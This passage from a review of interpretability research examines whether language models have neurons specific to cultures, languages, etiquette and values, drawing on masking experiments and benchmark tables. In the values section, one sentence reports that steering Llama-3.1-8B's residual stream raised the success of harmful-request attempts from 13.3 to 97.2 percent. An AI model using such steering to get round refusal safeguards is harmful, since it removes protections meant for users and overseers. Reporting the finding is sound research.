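| Pure culture neurons | 60 | 80 | 644 | 264 | 221 | 2,462 |
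| Share of culture neurons that are pure | 15% | 17% | 61% | 37% | 27% | 63% |

Overall, 51 percent of the culture neurons in the replication were pure, not far below the original average of 56.7 percent. But two thirds of the pure neurons were Chinese, and Danish and German had hardly any. Namazifard and Galke had also reported that Danish and Persian tended to have more culture neurons than English, whereas in the replication English had more than either.

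When Yamamoto and colleagues masked the language neurons or the full sets of culture neurons, perplexity rose most on texts in the matching language, as in the original study. When they masked only the pure neurons, perplexity hardly changed. They suspect that most of the neurons the method labels as cultural are really language neurons, which would explain why masking has little effect once the known language neurons are removed from the set.

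Masking the Danish and German sets may have done so little because they were small, but that can't explain the Chinese result, since the Chinese set contained 2,462 neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues' own method selected a China-specific set of similar size (2,667 neurons) in the same model. In all six models they tested, masking the China-specific set lowered scores more on questions about China than on questions about any of the other 15 cultures in BLEnD. Their method had an advantage because it used BLEnD questions to select the neurons, although those questions covered different topics from the test questions.

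They also tested the replicated neurons on questions about everyday life, general cultural knowledge and etiquette, all in English. Masking the language neurons, the full culture sets or the pure sets did not significantly change the scores. If the culture sets stored knowledge about China or Iran that the model could use in any language, masking them should have lowered the scores for those countries. Masking the language neurons should have little effect on this test. The masks had affected perplexity least on English texts, so a model without its Persian neurons can still process an English question about Iran.

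The two teams' experiments differed in several respects. Namazifard and Galke used the base version of Gemma-3-12B, which is trained only to continue text, while Yamamoto and colleagues used the version that Google had further trained to follow instructions. The passages they fed to the model may also have differed in length, which could change how often some neurons fire and move them across the one percent threshold. The replication also added tests of question answering, whereas the original relied on perplexity. The added tests cannot explain the whole difference in results, because the pure neurons also failed the perplexity test. The further training doesn't seem to have disrupted the method in general, since the language neurons and the full culture sets behaved as expected. Only the pure sets failed. Each comes from subtracting one noisy list of neurons from another, so small changes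 in either list can alter it a great deal.

### When the language of the question matters

Another possible explanation for the null result on English questions is that a model stores some knowledge of Chinese customs in a form it can reach more easily when asked in Chinese. Masking this knowledge would then do little harm to answers in English, even though the knowledge is about China.

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, found signs of such a link. They took everyday questions from BLEnD, such as the age at which children start preschool, and varied the country and the language separately. The resulting 9,500 questions cover seven languages, with 500 for each combination of country and language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored as follows:

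| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the US | 83 | 82 |
| Questions about China | 70 | 76 |

Switching to Chinese lowered the model's score on American questions by one point and raised its score on Chinese questions by six. If the model's knowledge of China were entirely separate from its command of Chinese, both scores should have changed by about the same amount. Averaged over eight models, scores on questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. Ying and colleagues call this effect "Cultural-Linguistic Synergy". It did not appear for Iran, where asking in Persian lowered the average score by 0.95 points, which they attribute to models with little or no Persian in their training data.

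Some of the gain may come from the grading. A short answer counts as correct if it matches one that local people gave, and the English answer lists are translations. A dish with one usual name in Chinese may have several in English, so a model answering in English could know the right dish and still be marked wrong.

The link between culture and language is also far from absolute. When Ying and colleagues asked questions in Spanish, seven of the eight models did better on life in the United States than on life in Spain. Llama-3-8B scored 74.5 on the American questions and 58.9 on the Spanish ones. Models can evidently use much of what they know about American life when answering in Spanish, even though they presumably learned most of it in English.

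Ying and colleagues then looked for the cause in the neurons of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each question, they recorded the five most active neurons in every layer while the model wrote its answer. They did this for the English and the Chinese version of the same question and calculated

specialised share = neurons active only in the Chinese version ÷ all neurons active in the Chinese version

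They compared this share for questions about the United States with the share for questions about China, and did the same for the other languages. Where asking in the local language helped, the share was generally higher for the local culture. This held for Llama-3-8B in Chinese, Indonesian, Korean and Persian, and for Qwen2.5-7B in Chinese and Korean. Spanish did not fit the pattern, perhaps because it is similar to English.

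The neuron analysis shows a correlation, and Ying and colleagues did not mask the specialised neurons to see whether the local language lost its advantage. They also chose neurons by how strongly they fired, which had proved a poor guide to which neurons matter for single facts in BERT. The wording of the answers might explain the result without any special store of cultural knowledge. An answer about a Chinese breakfast probably contains words with no close English equivalent, while an answer about an American one may contain some form of "hamburger" in both languages. The more the two answers differ, the more the active neurons will differ.

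### Changing the country or changing the language

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, compared the pathways through which a model reaches its answers. They turned 50 BLEnD questions into sentences for Gemma 2 2B to complete, such as "The most famous football player in the UK is". They used seven countries and seven language versions, treating British and American English, for example, as separate versions. To trace the pathways, they used transcoders, which are extra networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. A pathway is a network of links between these features, and each link has a weight w for the strength of its influence. The overlap between two pathways is

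overlap = sum of the smaller w for each link ÷ sum of the larger w for each link

It is 1 if the pathways are identical and 0 if they have no links in common.

Changing the language altered the pathways much more than changing the country. The overlap between pathways was 0.01 to 0.03 when questions about the same country were posed in different languages (English, Spanish, Chinese and Korean), compared with 0.04 to 0.60 when the country changed but the language didn't. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model stores cultural understanding mainly in pathways that depend on language.

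Their figures for English suggest that the number of words in a country's name also affects the overlap. The overlap was at least 0.30 between any two of South Korea, North Korea, the US and the UK, and at least 0.43 between any two of Spain, Mexico and China. Between a country in the first group and one in the second, it never exceeded 0.19. The UK therefore overlaps more with North Korea than with Spain, which is hard to explain by culture. But the English names in the first group all have two words, counting "the", while those in the second have one. An extra word moves everything after it along by one position, which would reduce the overlap if the method treats the same feature at two positions as two different features. Translation changes both the number and the order of the words, so this could also account for some of the near-zero overlap between languages.

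For the same country, pathways overlapped much less between the Korean of South and North Korea (0.06 to 0.38) than between British and American English (at least 0.89) or the Spanish of Spain and Mexico (at least 0.66). Cho and colleagues leave open whether linguistic, cultural or other differences explain this. They did not intervene on the pathways, so their results show which ones were active but not which ones the model needed for its answers.

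### How names and wording pass for culture

A text can seem rooted in a culture because of its names and word choice. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, measured how much these cues contribute. They studied model-written texts rather than neurons, but researchers who study neurons can also mistake such cues for culture.

They had 12 models write stories and news reports in English, French and Chinese about people in 18 occupations. From these texts they extracted 4,562 details that seemed to point to a culture. An automated judge rated how relevant each detail was to the English, French and Chinese contexts on a scale from 1 to 7. Details scored highest for the context that matched the language of their text, with an advantage of 2.4 to 4.8 points over the other two contexts. This gap could be mistaken for evidence that the models had adapted their texts to each culture.

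Feng and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which language each detail came from, and tested it as they removed surface cues. With the original wording, the classifier was right 99.1 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 72.1 percent after they translated everything into English, and to 55.8 percent when they also replaced names with a neutral token. Random guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time, so only about a third of the classifier's advantage over chance remained after both steps.

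The surviving third is an imprecise measure of cultural content. Translations can keep traces of the original phrasing, which would make the figure too high. Removing names can remove cultural content too, since a festival's name is part of what people know about it, and this would make the figure too low.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues deleted names and openly gendered words from the stories and had a classifier predict whether the main character was female or male. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction, its score fell from 0.999 to 0.634 on English stories, but from 0.998 to 0.994 on French stories, because French also marks gender through grammatical agreement. Subtracting the most obvious language neurons could similarly fail to remove the effect of language if the rest of the network still carries plenty of information about it.

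Neuron researchers could borrow these controls by translating the Persian part of MUREL into English, replacing the names, and checking whether the supposedly Iranian neurons still fire more on it than on translated Russian texts.

### Neurons found in English and tested in other languages

The neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues call culture-general are better evidence that some neurons handle culture in more than one language. The researchers selected these neurons using only English multiple-choice questions. They then masked them and asked about each of BLEnD's 16 cultures in its own language, 13 languages in all, with the model writing a short answer instead of choosing a letter. Accuracy fell in all six models, to between 3.5 and 18.8 points below the accuracy with random neurons masked. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 51.1 percent to 42.8 percent, compared with 49.1 percent when random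 neurons were masked. Masking neurons that only handle English wording could hardly cause such losses in a dozen other languages.

The largest drop, in Llama-3.1-8B, is hard to interpret because the same mask also lowered that model's score on English common-sense questions from 77 to 52 percent. The comparison also lacks non-cultural questions in the local languages, so it can't rule out that the masked neurons help the model recall facts of any kind.

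Models seem to use some of the same neurons for cultural questions in many languages, which supports a limited separation between culture and language. These results do not show that a model has neurons for one particular culture that are independent of that culture's language. The tilgul experiments and Yamamoto and colleagues' country-specific sets come closer to showing this, because the researchers selected those neurons using only English questions, so the language could not reveal the culture. But the questions still contained other cues, and the researchers tested these sets only in English.

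The grid of questions that Ying and colleagues built would allow a more direct test. If researchers masked a set of supposedly Chinese neurons, the possible explanations would predict different losses:

| What the masked neurons serve | China, asked in English | China, asked in Chinese | US, asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese culture in any language | Worse | Worse | Unchanged |
| The Chinese language | Unchanged | Worse | Worse |
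| Chinese culture, but only in Chinese | Unchanged | Worse | Unchanged |

In the replication, masking the full set of Chinese culture neurons left answers in English unchanged but made the model worse at predicting Chinese texts. This result counts against the first row but fits the other two. Masking the pure Chinese neurons had little effect in either language, which fits none of the rows well.

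## Do holidays, customs and social norms share the same neurons?

Culture-general neurons help models answer questions about many countries in many languages, but cultural questions vary in kind, from what people eat at a festival to whether it is rude to finish a meal or how much people in a country value obedience. To find out whether models use the same neurons for all of these, Yamamoto and colleagues selected neurons using questions about food, work and sport, masked those neurons, and tested the models on other topics. Scores fell on most of the cultural tests, but by very different amounts. Questions about etiquette also seem to depend on neurons that matter little for everyday facts.

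### From food and sport to holidays

In Gemma-3-12B, the selection produced 8,087 culture-general neurons, or 0.7 percent of the total. Masking them lowered accuracy on BLEnD questions about education, family and holidays from 64.2 to 37.9 percent, while masking the same number of random neurons left it at 63.6 percent on average. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the model lost about two thirds of its accuracy above chance. Neurons chosen for questions about snacks and football evidently also help the model answer questions about other parts of daily life.

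Yamamoto and colleagues report only one combined score for the three test topics, so the effect on holidays alone is unknown. BLEnD also groups holidays with celebrations and leisure, so even a separate score for this topic would cover more than holidays.

The mask very likely lowered accuracy on the holiday questions too. If they make up a third of the test, the intact model answers them as well as the rest, and the mask has no effect on them, then accuracy on education and family would have to fall to 24.8 percent to bring the average down to 37.9 percent. That is no better than guessing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 18.2 percent, well below guessing. But accuracy could still have fallen much less on the holiday questions than on the others.

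Masking more neurons in Gemma-3-12B lowered accuracy on BLEnD only slightly. It fell from 37.9 to 36.4 percent when Yamamoto and colleagues doubled the share of MLP neurons selected, and to 35.3 percent when they tripled it. This fits the modular view, in which masking a small set of neurons causes most of the loss in accuracy. The CulturalBench results fit it less well, because accuracy fell from 62.0 to 57.5 percent with the doubled share and to 55.5 percent with the tripled one. The extra neurons were also less specific to culture, since tripling the share lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday common sense, by 5.9 points, about as much as on CulturalBench.

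### Facts, etiquette and values

Yamamoto and colleagues ran the same masked models on three other cultural tests: CulturalBench for facts, NormAd for etiquette and WorldValuesBench for values. For comparison, they used CommonsenseQA and two tests of language understanding, QNLI and MRPC. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing.

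A drop of six points means different things on different tests, because guessing scores 20 percent on one and 50 on another. It is fairer to compare how much of the score above chance each mask removed:

share lost = (intact score − masked score) ÷ (intact score − guessing score)

For Gemma-3-12B, the results were:

| Test | Guessing | Intact model | Culture-general neurons masked | Random neurons masked | Share lost to the culture-general mask |
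|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD (education, family, holidays) | 25.0 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 67% |
| CulturalBench | 25.0 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 30% |
| NormAd | 33.3 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 26% |
| WorldValuesBench | 49.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 39% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 8% |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 10% |
| MRPC | 50.0 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | None |

The mask lowered the model's score on WorldValuesBench by 5.6 points, about a third of the drop on CulturalBench. But the intact model scored only 14 points above guessing on WorldValuesBench, so it lost a larger share of its margin over guessing there than on CulturalBench. The drop on QNLI was within the range for random masks, whose scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

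The same calculation for all six models shows how far the pattern holds:

| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67% | 30% | 26% | 39% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59% | 21% | 25% | 24% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74% | 38% | 33% | 29% | 11% |
| phi-4 | 74% | 39% | 30% | Gained 10% | 16% |
| Falcon3-10B | 68% | 32% | 30% | Gained 14% | 13% |
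| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 74% | 70% | 87% | 44% |

In five of the six models, masking the neurons removed about a quarter to a third of the above-chance score on etiquette, compared with 3 to 16 percent on common sense. This is good evidence that neurons found with everyday facts also help with etiquette. The evidence for values is weaker, because only three models showed a significantly larger drop on WorldValuesBench than with random neurons, compared with five for NormAd and CulturalBench and all six for BLEnD.

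Yamamoto and colleagues say in their abstract that performance on general language tests "remains largely unaffected". This mostly holds for QNLI and MRPC, but the drop on CommonsenseQA was statistically significant in every model except Gemma-3-27B. They point out that some CommonsenseQA questions are cultural, such as which island country ferrets are popular in (the expected answer is Great Britain). Rescoring the test without such questions would show how much of the drop comes from them.

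In Llama-3.1-8B, the culture-general mask lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 25 points. On QNLI, the masked model scored 48.6 percent, slightly worse than guessing. This model is easier to damage in general, since random masks of the same size lowered its QNLI score from 64.4 to 55.8 percent and its CommonsenseQA score by about 4 points. But the drop in CommonsenseQA accuracy was about six times as large with the culture-general mask as with the random ones. The selected neurons in Llama must therefore contribute a good deal to tasks unrelated to culture, and their large effect on etiquette and values is weak evidence of where the model stores either.

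Masking raised the WorldValuesBench score from 65.0 to 66.5 in phi-4 and from 58.0 to 59.2 in Falcon3-10B. These gains could come from less extreme answers rather than a better understanding of values. The test gives partial credit according to how close the model's answer is to a country's majority answer, so an answer near the middle of the scale always earns about half the credit or more. Either way, the results from these two models provide no evidence that values depend on the neurons found with everyday facts.

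The format of the questions also affects the size of the loss. With the same mask, five of the models lost only 16 to 25 percent of their correct answers on the short-answer questions in local languages, while Llama lost 53 percent. This may be because the neurons were selected using multiple-choice questions, so some of them may help the model choose among options. It may also be because the wrong options in BLEnD are answers from other countries. A model with less precise information about British life might still answer "fruit" when asked about preschool snacks, but have trouble choosing among four plausible snacks. On either explanation, the multiple-choice scores understate how much cultural knowledge the masked models retain.

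### Neurons found with facts and with etiquette

Yamamoto and colleagues also ran the selection on etiquette in Gemma-3-12B. They used half of NormAd to select neurons and the other half for testing. As a control, they removed the country's name from each story's prompt, which cancels out neurons that help the model judge behaviour in any country.

Of the 7,989 neurons found with etiquette and the 8,087 found with everyday facts, 1,347 were in both sets. Two random sets with the same mix of MLP and attention neurons would share about 75, so the overlap is about 18 times what chance would produce. Even so, most neurons in each set are not in the other.

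The next step was to mask the shared neurons and the rest of each set separately:

| Neurons masked | Number | BLEnD | NormAd (test half) | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.2 | 55.4 | 64.1 | 79.7 |
| All found with facts | 8,087 | 37.9 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 75.1 |
| All found with etiquette | 7,989 | 47.4 | 49.7 | 60.1 | 77.8 |
| In both sets | 1,347 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 62.6 | 79.1 |
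| Facts only | 6,740 | 51.4 | 51.1 | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Etiquette only | 6,642 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| In either set | 14,729 | 34.7 | 47.1 | 54.5 | 73.8 |

If facts and etiquette had separate neurons, masking either group would lower the score on its own test but not on the other. The etiquette-only neurons come close to this pattern, since masking them lowered the score on NormAd, the etiquette test, by 4.9 points and the score on BLEnD, the facts test, by only 2.0. BLEnD is sensitive enough to detect damage, because other masks of similar size lowered its score by 13 points or more.

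By contrast, masking the facts-only neurons lowered the BLEnD score by 12.8 points but also lowered the NormAd score by 4.3, almost as much as masking the etiquette-only neurons did. Neuropsychologists call such a one-sided result a single dissociation and treat it as weaker evidence for separate systems than a double dissociation, in which each kind of damage spares the other ability.

A likely explanation is that judging etiquette, such as Michael's behaviour at the Egyptian dinner party, requires a model to know the local custom and apply it to what he did. A question about a common snack requires only knowledge of customs. Damage to factual knowledge would then impair both tests, while damage to the judging step would impair only NormAd.

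The experiment therefore supports partial sharing of neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that a single neuron can serve both knowledge and values, and that the two are not separable. Thousands of neurons that scored too low on etiquette to enter the etiquette set still mattered for etiquette, so the first claim is well founded. The second claim goes too far, because the model lost 6,642 etiquette neurons and still answered almost all of the factual questions it had answered before.

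The test format could also have produced the one-sided result. NormAd requires an answer of yes, no or neutral, and the etiquette-only neurons may help the model give such answers whenever a country's name matters, even if the question isn't about manners. Questions about manners in BLEnD's format would separate the two explanations. Yamamoto and colleagues also suspect that the etiquette set is noisier, because they selected it with only 5,048 items on a narrow subject, fewer than half as many as for everyday facts. A noisy set would include irrelevant neurons, which could be masked without harming BLEnD, but this would not explain why the same mask harmed NormAd.

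The 1,347 shared neurons scored highly on both tests, but masking them also had an uneven effect, lowering the BLEnD score by 9.0 points and the NormAd score by only 1.3. In the main experiment, masking six times as many random neurons lowered the NormAd score by about 1 point. Per neuron, masking the shared set lowered the BLEnD score more than three times as much as masking the facts-only set. So a high attribution score on etiquette did not reliably identify the neurons whose removal hurts performance on etiquette.

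One reason may be that other neurons can take over, as the results for values suggest. The facts-only, shared and etiquette-only neurons don't overlap, and masking each group separately lowered the WorldValuesBench score by 1.8, 1.5 and 1.1 points. Masking all three at once lowered it by 9.6 points, more than twice the sum. Each group therefore seems able to partly make up for the loss of the others, which is closer to the distributed view. If the model had kept its knowledge of values in just one group, masking that group alone would have caused nearly all of the drop.

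### Stored knowledge or a culture switch?

Culture-general neurons might store pieces of cultural knowledge, or they might signal that a question is about culture and so change how the rest of the model answers it. Either would explain why masking these neurons lowers scores on several cultural tests at once.

To distinguish these possibilities, Yamamoto and colleagues examined the scores of individual neurons in Gemma-3-12B on each of the selection questions. A switch should help with most cultural questions, while a neuron for one subject, such as food, should help mainly with that subject. They included only questions for which the model gave the right answer a probability above 0.5.

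The top-scoring culture-general neuron had a positive attribution score on only 29 percent of the questions. It scored high on questions about food, work and sport, and about many countries. Neurons in the middle and at the bottom of the ranking showed the same pattern, with positive scores on 20 to 30 percent of questions. Even the top neuron for Iran helped with only 38 percent of the questions about Iran, while a neuron that activated knowledge of Iran in general should help with most of them. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode concepts and that each is useful for a limited range of questions.

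The low percentages are striking because a neuron's score on a question comes from the token where it helps most, so a score of zero or less means that, by this estimate, the neuron did not help at any token. But a gradient estimate can miss the effect of a strongly active neuron, because changing its activation slightly may make no difference even though turning it off would. The top-scoring neuron is also a query neuron in an attention module, where gradient estimates are especially likely to miss real effects. The other two culture-general neurons are in MLP layers and gave similar results, so the problem with query neurons can't be the whole explanation. Masking each neuron by itself and rerunning the questions would be a more direct test.

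The selection procedure may also have removed the switches. Yamamoto and colleagues first discarded the neurons that scored highest on CountryRC, a task that only requires the model to keep track of a country's name. A switch for Iranian culture would have to receive or pass on the information that the question is about Iran, and this filter targets neurons that carry such information. The remaining neurons could hold cultural knowledge while discarded ones control access to it.

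It is also hard to name a single concept that would help with 29 percent of questions on three unrelated subjects in 16 countries. Zou, Jiao and Hu argue in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that individual neurons often have several meanings and mix cultural knowledge with responses to particular words. One would expect such a mixture to produce a scattered pattern like the top neuron's. The instance-level results are therefore evidence against a single neuron that switches on for all cultural questions, but they don't show that each neuron stores one identifiable piece of knowledge.

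### What a test of norms measures

A model can fail a question about a norm even if it has learned the norm. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Culture Within* with 9,261 everyday scenarios based on documented norms in 75 countries. They asked three models, including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, for advice on how to behave, and sometimes added a false statement about the local norm. Given only that a meal takes place in Sweden, Llama answered that declining a second helping is polite, but it answered that declining is impolite there when the prompt included that false claim.

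False statements in the prompt lowered the share of Gemma's advice that matched the documented norm from 63.2 to 16.2 percent. To test whether the model still encoded the norms, Arif and colleagues blocked attention to the false statement from the later parts of the prompt and from the answer. In scenarios where Gemma had given the right advice when the prompt specified only the country, this raised the share of correct advice from 17.6 to 85.7 percent. In scenarios where its advice had been wrong with only the country specified, the share rose only from 7.0 to 25.8 percent. So in most cases the model still encoded the norm but followed the prompt.

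This experiment intervened on attention, not on individual neurons, and the prompts Yamamoto and colleagues used for NormAd don't state any norm. But it shows that a correct judgement depends on both whether a model has the relevant knowledge and how it weighs that knowledge. When a mask lowers a NormAd score, the masked neurons may have stored the norm or helped the model use it instead of relying on a default.

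Arif and colleagues found that models default to Anglophone norms. When no country was named, the models' advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. The default is also enough to answer many multiple-choice questions correctly. With two options and no country named, Gemma chose the right answer 77.8 percent of the time. Naming the country raised this to 83.7 percent, so only 5.9 of the 33.7 points above chance depended on knowing where the scene took place.

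If NormAd is at all similar, much of a model's score on it reflects manners common to many countries, and masking cultural neurons would not affect that part of the score. Gemma-3-12B's 26 percent loss might then be a large part of the knowledge that varies between countries, and etiquette might depend on the culture-general neurons more than the table suggests. Repeating the masking experiment on NormAd with the country's name removed would help settle this by showing how much of the score doesn't depend on the country.

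### Neurons for values

Several other groups have searched for neurons linked to values or moral judgement. Most studied which values a model expresses, whereas Yamamoto and colleagues tested a model's knowledge of the values people hold in a given country. A model can have learned that people in a country value tradition highly without giving traditional advice itself.

Neuron labels are the weakest kind of evidence. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) used automatically written descriptions of neurons to count how many of the neurons active during moral dilemmas were related to ethics. The study explicitly leaves open whether these ethics-related neurons are responsible for the model's verdicts, since a description covers only what a neuron responds to.

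*Following the Whispers of Values* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the culture experiments. It covers twelve values, including patriotism, harmony and dedication, which it calls Chinese Social Values. The researchers used a language model to write dilemmas in which one choice upholds a value and the other violates it, with 6,000 dilemmas per value for selecting neurons and 200 for testing. They recorded how often each neuron fired on the texts for each value and kept the 1.5 to 2 percent with the lowest entropy, as in the search for language neurons. Finally, they masked the neurons for one value at a time and prompted four models to rate their support for each choice as a percentage.

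When Hu and colleagues masked the neurons for one value, support for that value was usually among the four that fell most. This criterion is lenient, because any given value would be among the top four of twelve a third of the time by chance. The most informative result is that the neuron sets for justice and the rule of law overlapped heavily, and masking either set strongly affected support for the other value. Neurons selected with Chinese texts also had larger effects than those selected with English texts, so the language of the material matters here too.

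The texts used for selection may have made the neurons look more specific than they are. Each text included a rationale for the choice in line with the value, and a rationale about patriotism probably uses different words from one about friendliness. A neuron that responds to the word "motherland" would have low entropy even if it were unrelated to the model's preferences. Masking only partly addresses this problem, because the test dilemmas cover the same themes as the selection texts.

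In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to control for subject matter by comparing each value with its opposite. They used Shalom Schwartz's standard psychological theory, which sorts values into four broad groups. One of these, conservation, includes tradition and conformity, so it is the closest to customs and social norms. They told a model to adopt either a value or its opposite while answering questions about everyday situations. They counted a neuron as a value neuron if the share of prompts that activated it differed by at least three percentage points between the two conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4 percent of neurons met this criterion.

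To push the model towards a value, Su and colleagues strengthened the neurons that favoured it and removed positive activity from those that favoured its opposite, rather than masking these neurons completely. An automated judge then rated how strongly the answers expressed the value, from 1 to 5. For conservation, editing the neurons found with their method produced an average rating of 4.15, compared with 3.65 to 3.85 for neurons found with three older methods. Making the same changes to random neurons had no substantial effect.

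These neurons affect the answers, but they may not represent the model's own values. The selection relied on instructions to adopt a value, so some of the neurons may instead help the model play a role. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) examined this difference for ten of Schwartz's values, including tradition and conformity. They compared answers that expressed a value without an instruction to do so and answers given after an instruction to prioritise it. For each case, they calculated the average direction in the residual stream that separated answers expressing the value from answers that didn't. They then looked for MLP neurons whose fixed output vectors point along those directions.

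Some neurons contributed to what the two directions had in common, and others to only one direction. Han and colleagues found that strengthening either kind made models express the value more, though the shared neurons often had the larger effect. The part found only under instruction was similar for all ten values, which suggests that it has more to do with following instructions than with any particular value. When they added what these ten parts had in common to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, attempts to make it answer harmful requests succeeded 97.2 percent of the time on one test, up from 13.3 percent.

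The same ambiguity affects WorldValuesBench. In Yamamoto and colleagues' version, the prompt tells the model to answer a survey question as a person from a certain country. A mask could lower the score either by removing knowledge of that country's values or by making the model worse at role-playing. Asking directly how most people in the country answer would avoid the role-play.

Values also seem to be related inside the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, Han and colleagues found that two dimensions captured 72.5 percent of the variation among the ten shared value directions, and that their arrangement resembled the circle in Schwartz's theory, where compatible values are neighbours and conflicting ones are opposite. If the model stored tradition, conformity and the other values separately, there would be no reason to expect this arrangement. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026)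 puts more emphasis on separation, reporting distinct directions for different moral concerns, each made up of finer features, and showing that changing them alters the models' moral behaviour in predictable ways. But a direction can involve many neurons, and those neurons can also contribute to other directions, so moral concerns with distinct directions may still share neurons.

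## How far do the neurons of different traditions overlap?

Different traditions share some neurons in language models. When Yamamoto and colleagues masked the neurons for each of eight countries in six models, answers about that country suffered most, but answers about other countries got worse too. History and geography only partly explain which other countries were affected.

### Masking one country at a time

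The eight countries are China, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US. Yamamoto and colleagues masked each country's neurons in turn and tested the models on BLEnD's questions about education, family and holidays in all 16 places. They ranked the places by drop in score, with 1 for the largest, and averaged the ranks over the six models.

Each column of the table except the last shows the effect of masking one country's neurons. The last column averages each place's ranks across the columns where another country's neurons are masked.

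| Questions about | Mexico | Spain | UK | US | China | South Korea | Indonesia | Iran | Average under other countries' masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.17 | 4.33 | 10.17 | 6.33 | 10.50 | 6.17 | 9.00 | 9.17 | 7.95 |
| Spain | 3.83 | 2.00 | 3.17 | 7.83 | 3.67 | 5.50 | 7.17 | 9.33 | 5.79 |
| UK | 8.67 | 3.17 | 1.17 | 5.67 | 7.83 | 9.67 | 8.17 | 10.83 | 7.71 |
| US | 7.00 | 7.33 | 5.17 | 1.67 | 8.17 | 11.67 | 7.83 | 11.17 | 8.33 |
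| China | 10.00 | 7.00 | 9.83 | 7.33 | 1.00 | 4.33 | 9.83 | 8.33 | 8.10 |
| South Korea | 9.50 | 10.33 | 10.33 | 9.67 | 10.83 | 1.00 | 8.33 | 11.33 | 10.05 |
| Indonesia | 4.00 | 4.67 | 8.00 | 6.33 | 8.83 | 5.33 | 1.17 | 4.00 | 5.88 |
| Iran | 10.00 | 8.50 | 11.67 | 8.83 | 6.33 | 9.50 | 11.50 | 3.50 | 9.48 |
| Algeria | 10.33 | 13.17 | 7.33 | 8.00 | 14.17 | 12.33 | 9.67 | 8.00 | 10.38 |
| Assam | 10.83 | 11.17 | 9.83 | 12.00 | 12.17 | 11.00 | 8.50 | 9.83 | 10.67 |
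| Azerbaijan | 8.17 | 8.33 | 7.67 | 8.17 | 5.67 | 9.67 | 11.33 | 4.83 | 7.98 |
| Ethiopia | 11.50 | 14.00 | 14.33 | 12.50 | 13.50 | 12.33 | 12.50 | 12.83 | 12.94 |
| Greece | 12.50 | 8.17 | 7.67 | 8.17 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 10.67 | 8.50 | 9.04 |
| Nigeria | 9.00 | 12.83 | 9.67 | 11.00 | 7.50 | 11.67 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 9.33 |
| North Korea | 11.67 | 12.83 | 13.00 | 12.50 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 11.33 | 13.00 | 11.04 |
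| West Java | 7.83 | 8.17 | 7.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 5.33 | 7.67 |

The target country has the lowest figure in every column. China and South Korea came first in all six models, and Mexico came first in five and second in the other, for an average of 1.17. Iran's result is much weaker, since its average of 3.50 is only half a place ahead of Indonesia's under the same mask.

On CulturalBench, whose questions were not used to select the neurons, scores also tended to fall most for the target country. NormAd's etiquette stories showed no clear pattern, and Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode everyday facts more than etiquette and values.

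Ranks don't show how large the damage was, because some place has to come second even if a mask lowers scores for almost no place but its target. By contrast, masking the Indonesian neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered BLEnD scores for every place, which may mean that these neurons help with the task itself.

Filtering out name-tracking and widely shared neurons left 62 to 90 percent of each country's roughly 3,400 candidates in Gemma-3-12B, but only 18 to 40 percent of roughly 2,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. This may mean that countries share more of their important neurons in Llama, but name-tracking neurons probably explain part of the difference, since they had an unusually large effect in that model.

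Yamamoto and colleagues notice that South Korea's set of neurons tends to be large and infer that models have more neurons dedicated to that country. Its set is the largest of the eight in four models but the smallest in Gemma-3-12B.

### Do related countries share neurons?

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that countries related by history or geography share neurons. To check this, they grouped the 16 places into Asia, Africa, the Americas and Europe, and compared average ranks inside and outside the target's region, excluding the target. If region made no difference, both averages would be about 9. Masking Spain's neurons gave averages of 5.67 inside Europe and 9.44 outside it, and masking the UK's gave 5.42 and 9.54.

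These regional averages are based on very few places. BLEnD has only three European countries, so Spain's figure is the average of the UK (3.17) and Greece (8.17). Greece's rank was almost the same when the masked neurons were Chinese or South Korean, so the apparent European cluster is mostly a link between Spain and the UK.

For Indonesia, the average rank was 8.97 inside Asia and 9.00 outside. The Asian figure is that low largely because of West Java, which had an average rank of 2.00. Without West Java, the Asian average is 10.14, which is worse than the average for the other continents. West Java is a province of Indonesia, so its result is weak evidence about overlap between separate traditions. It does show that the method can detect shared neurons where one would most expect them.

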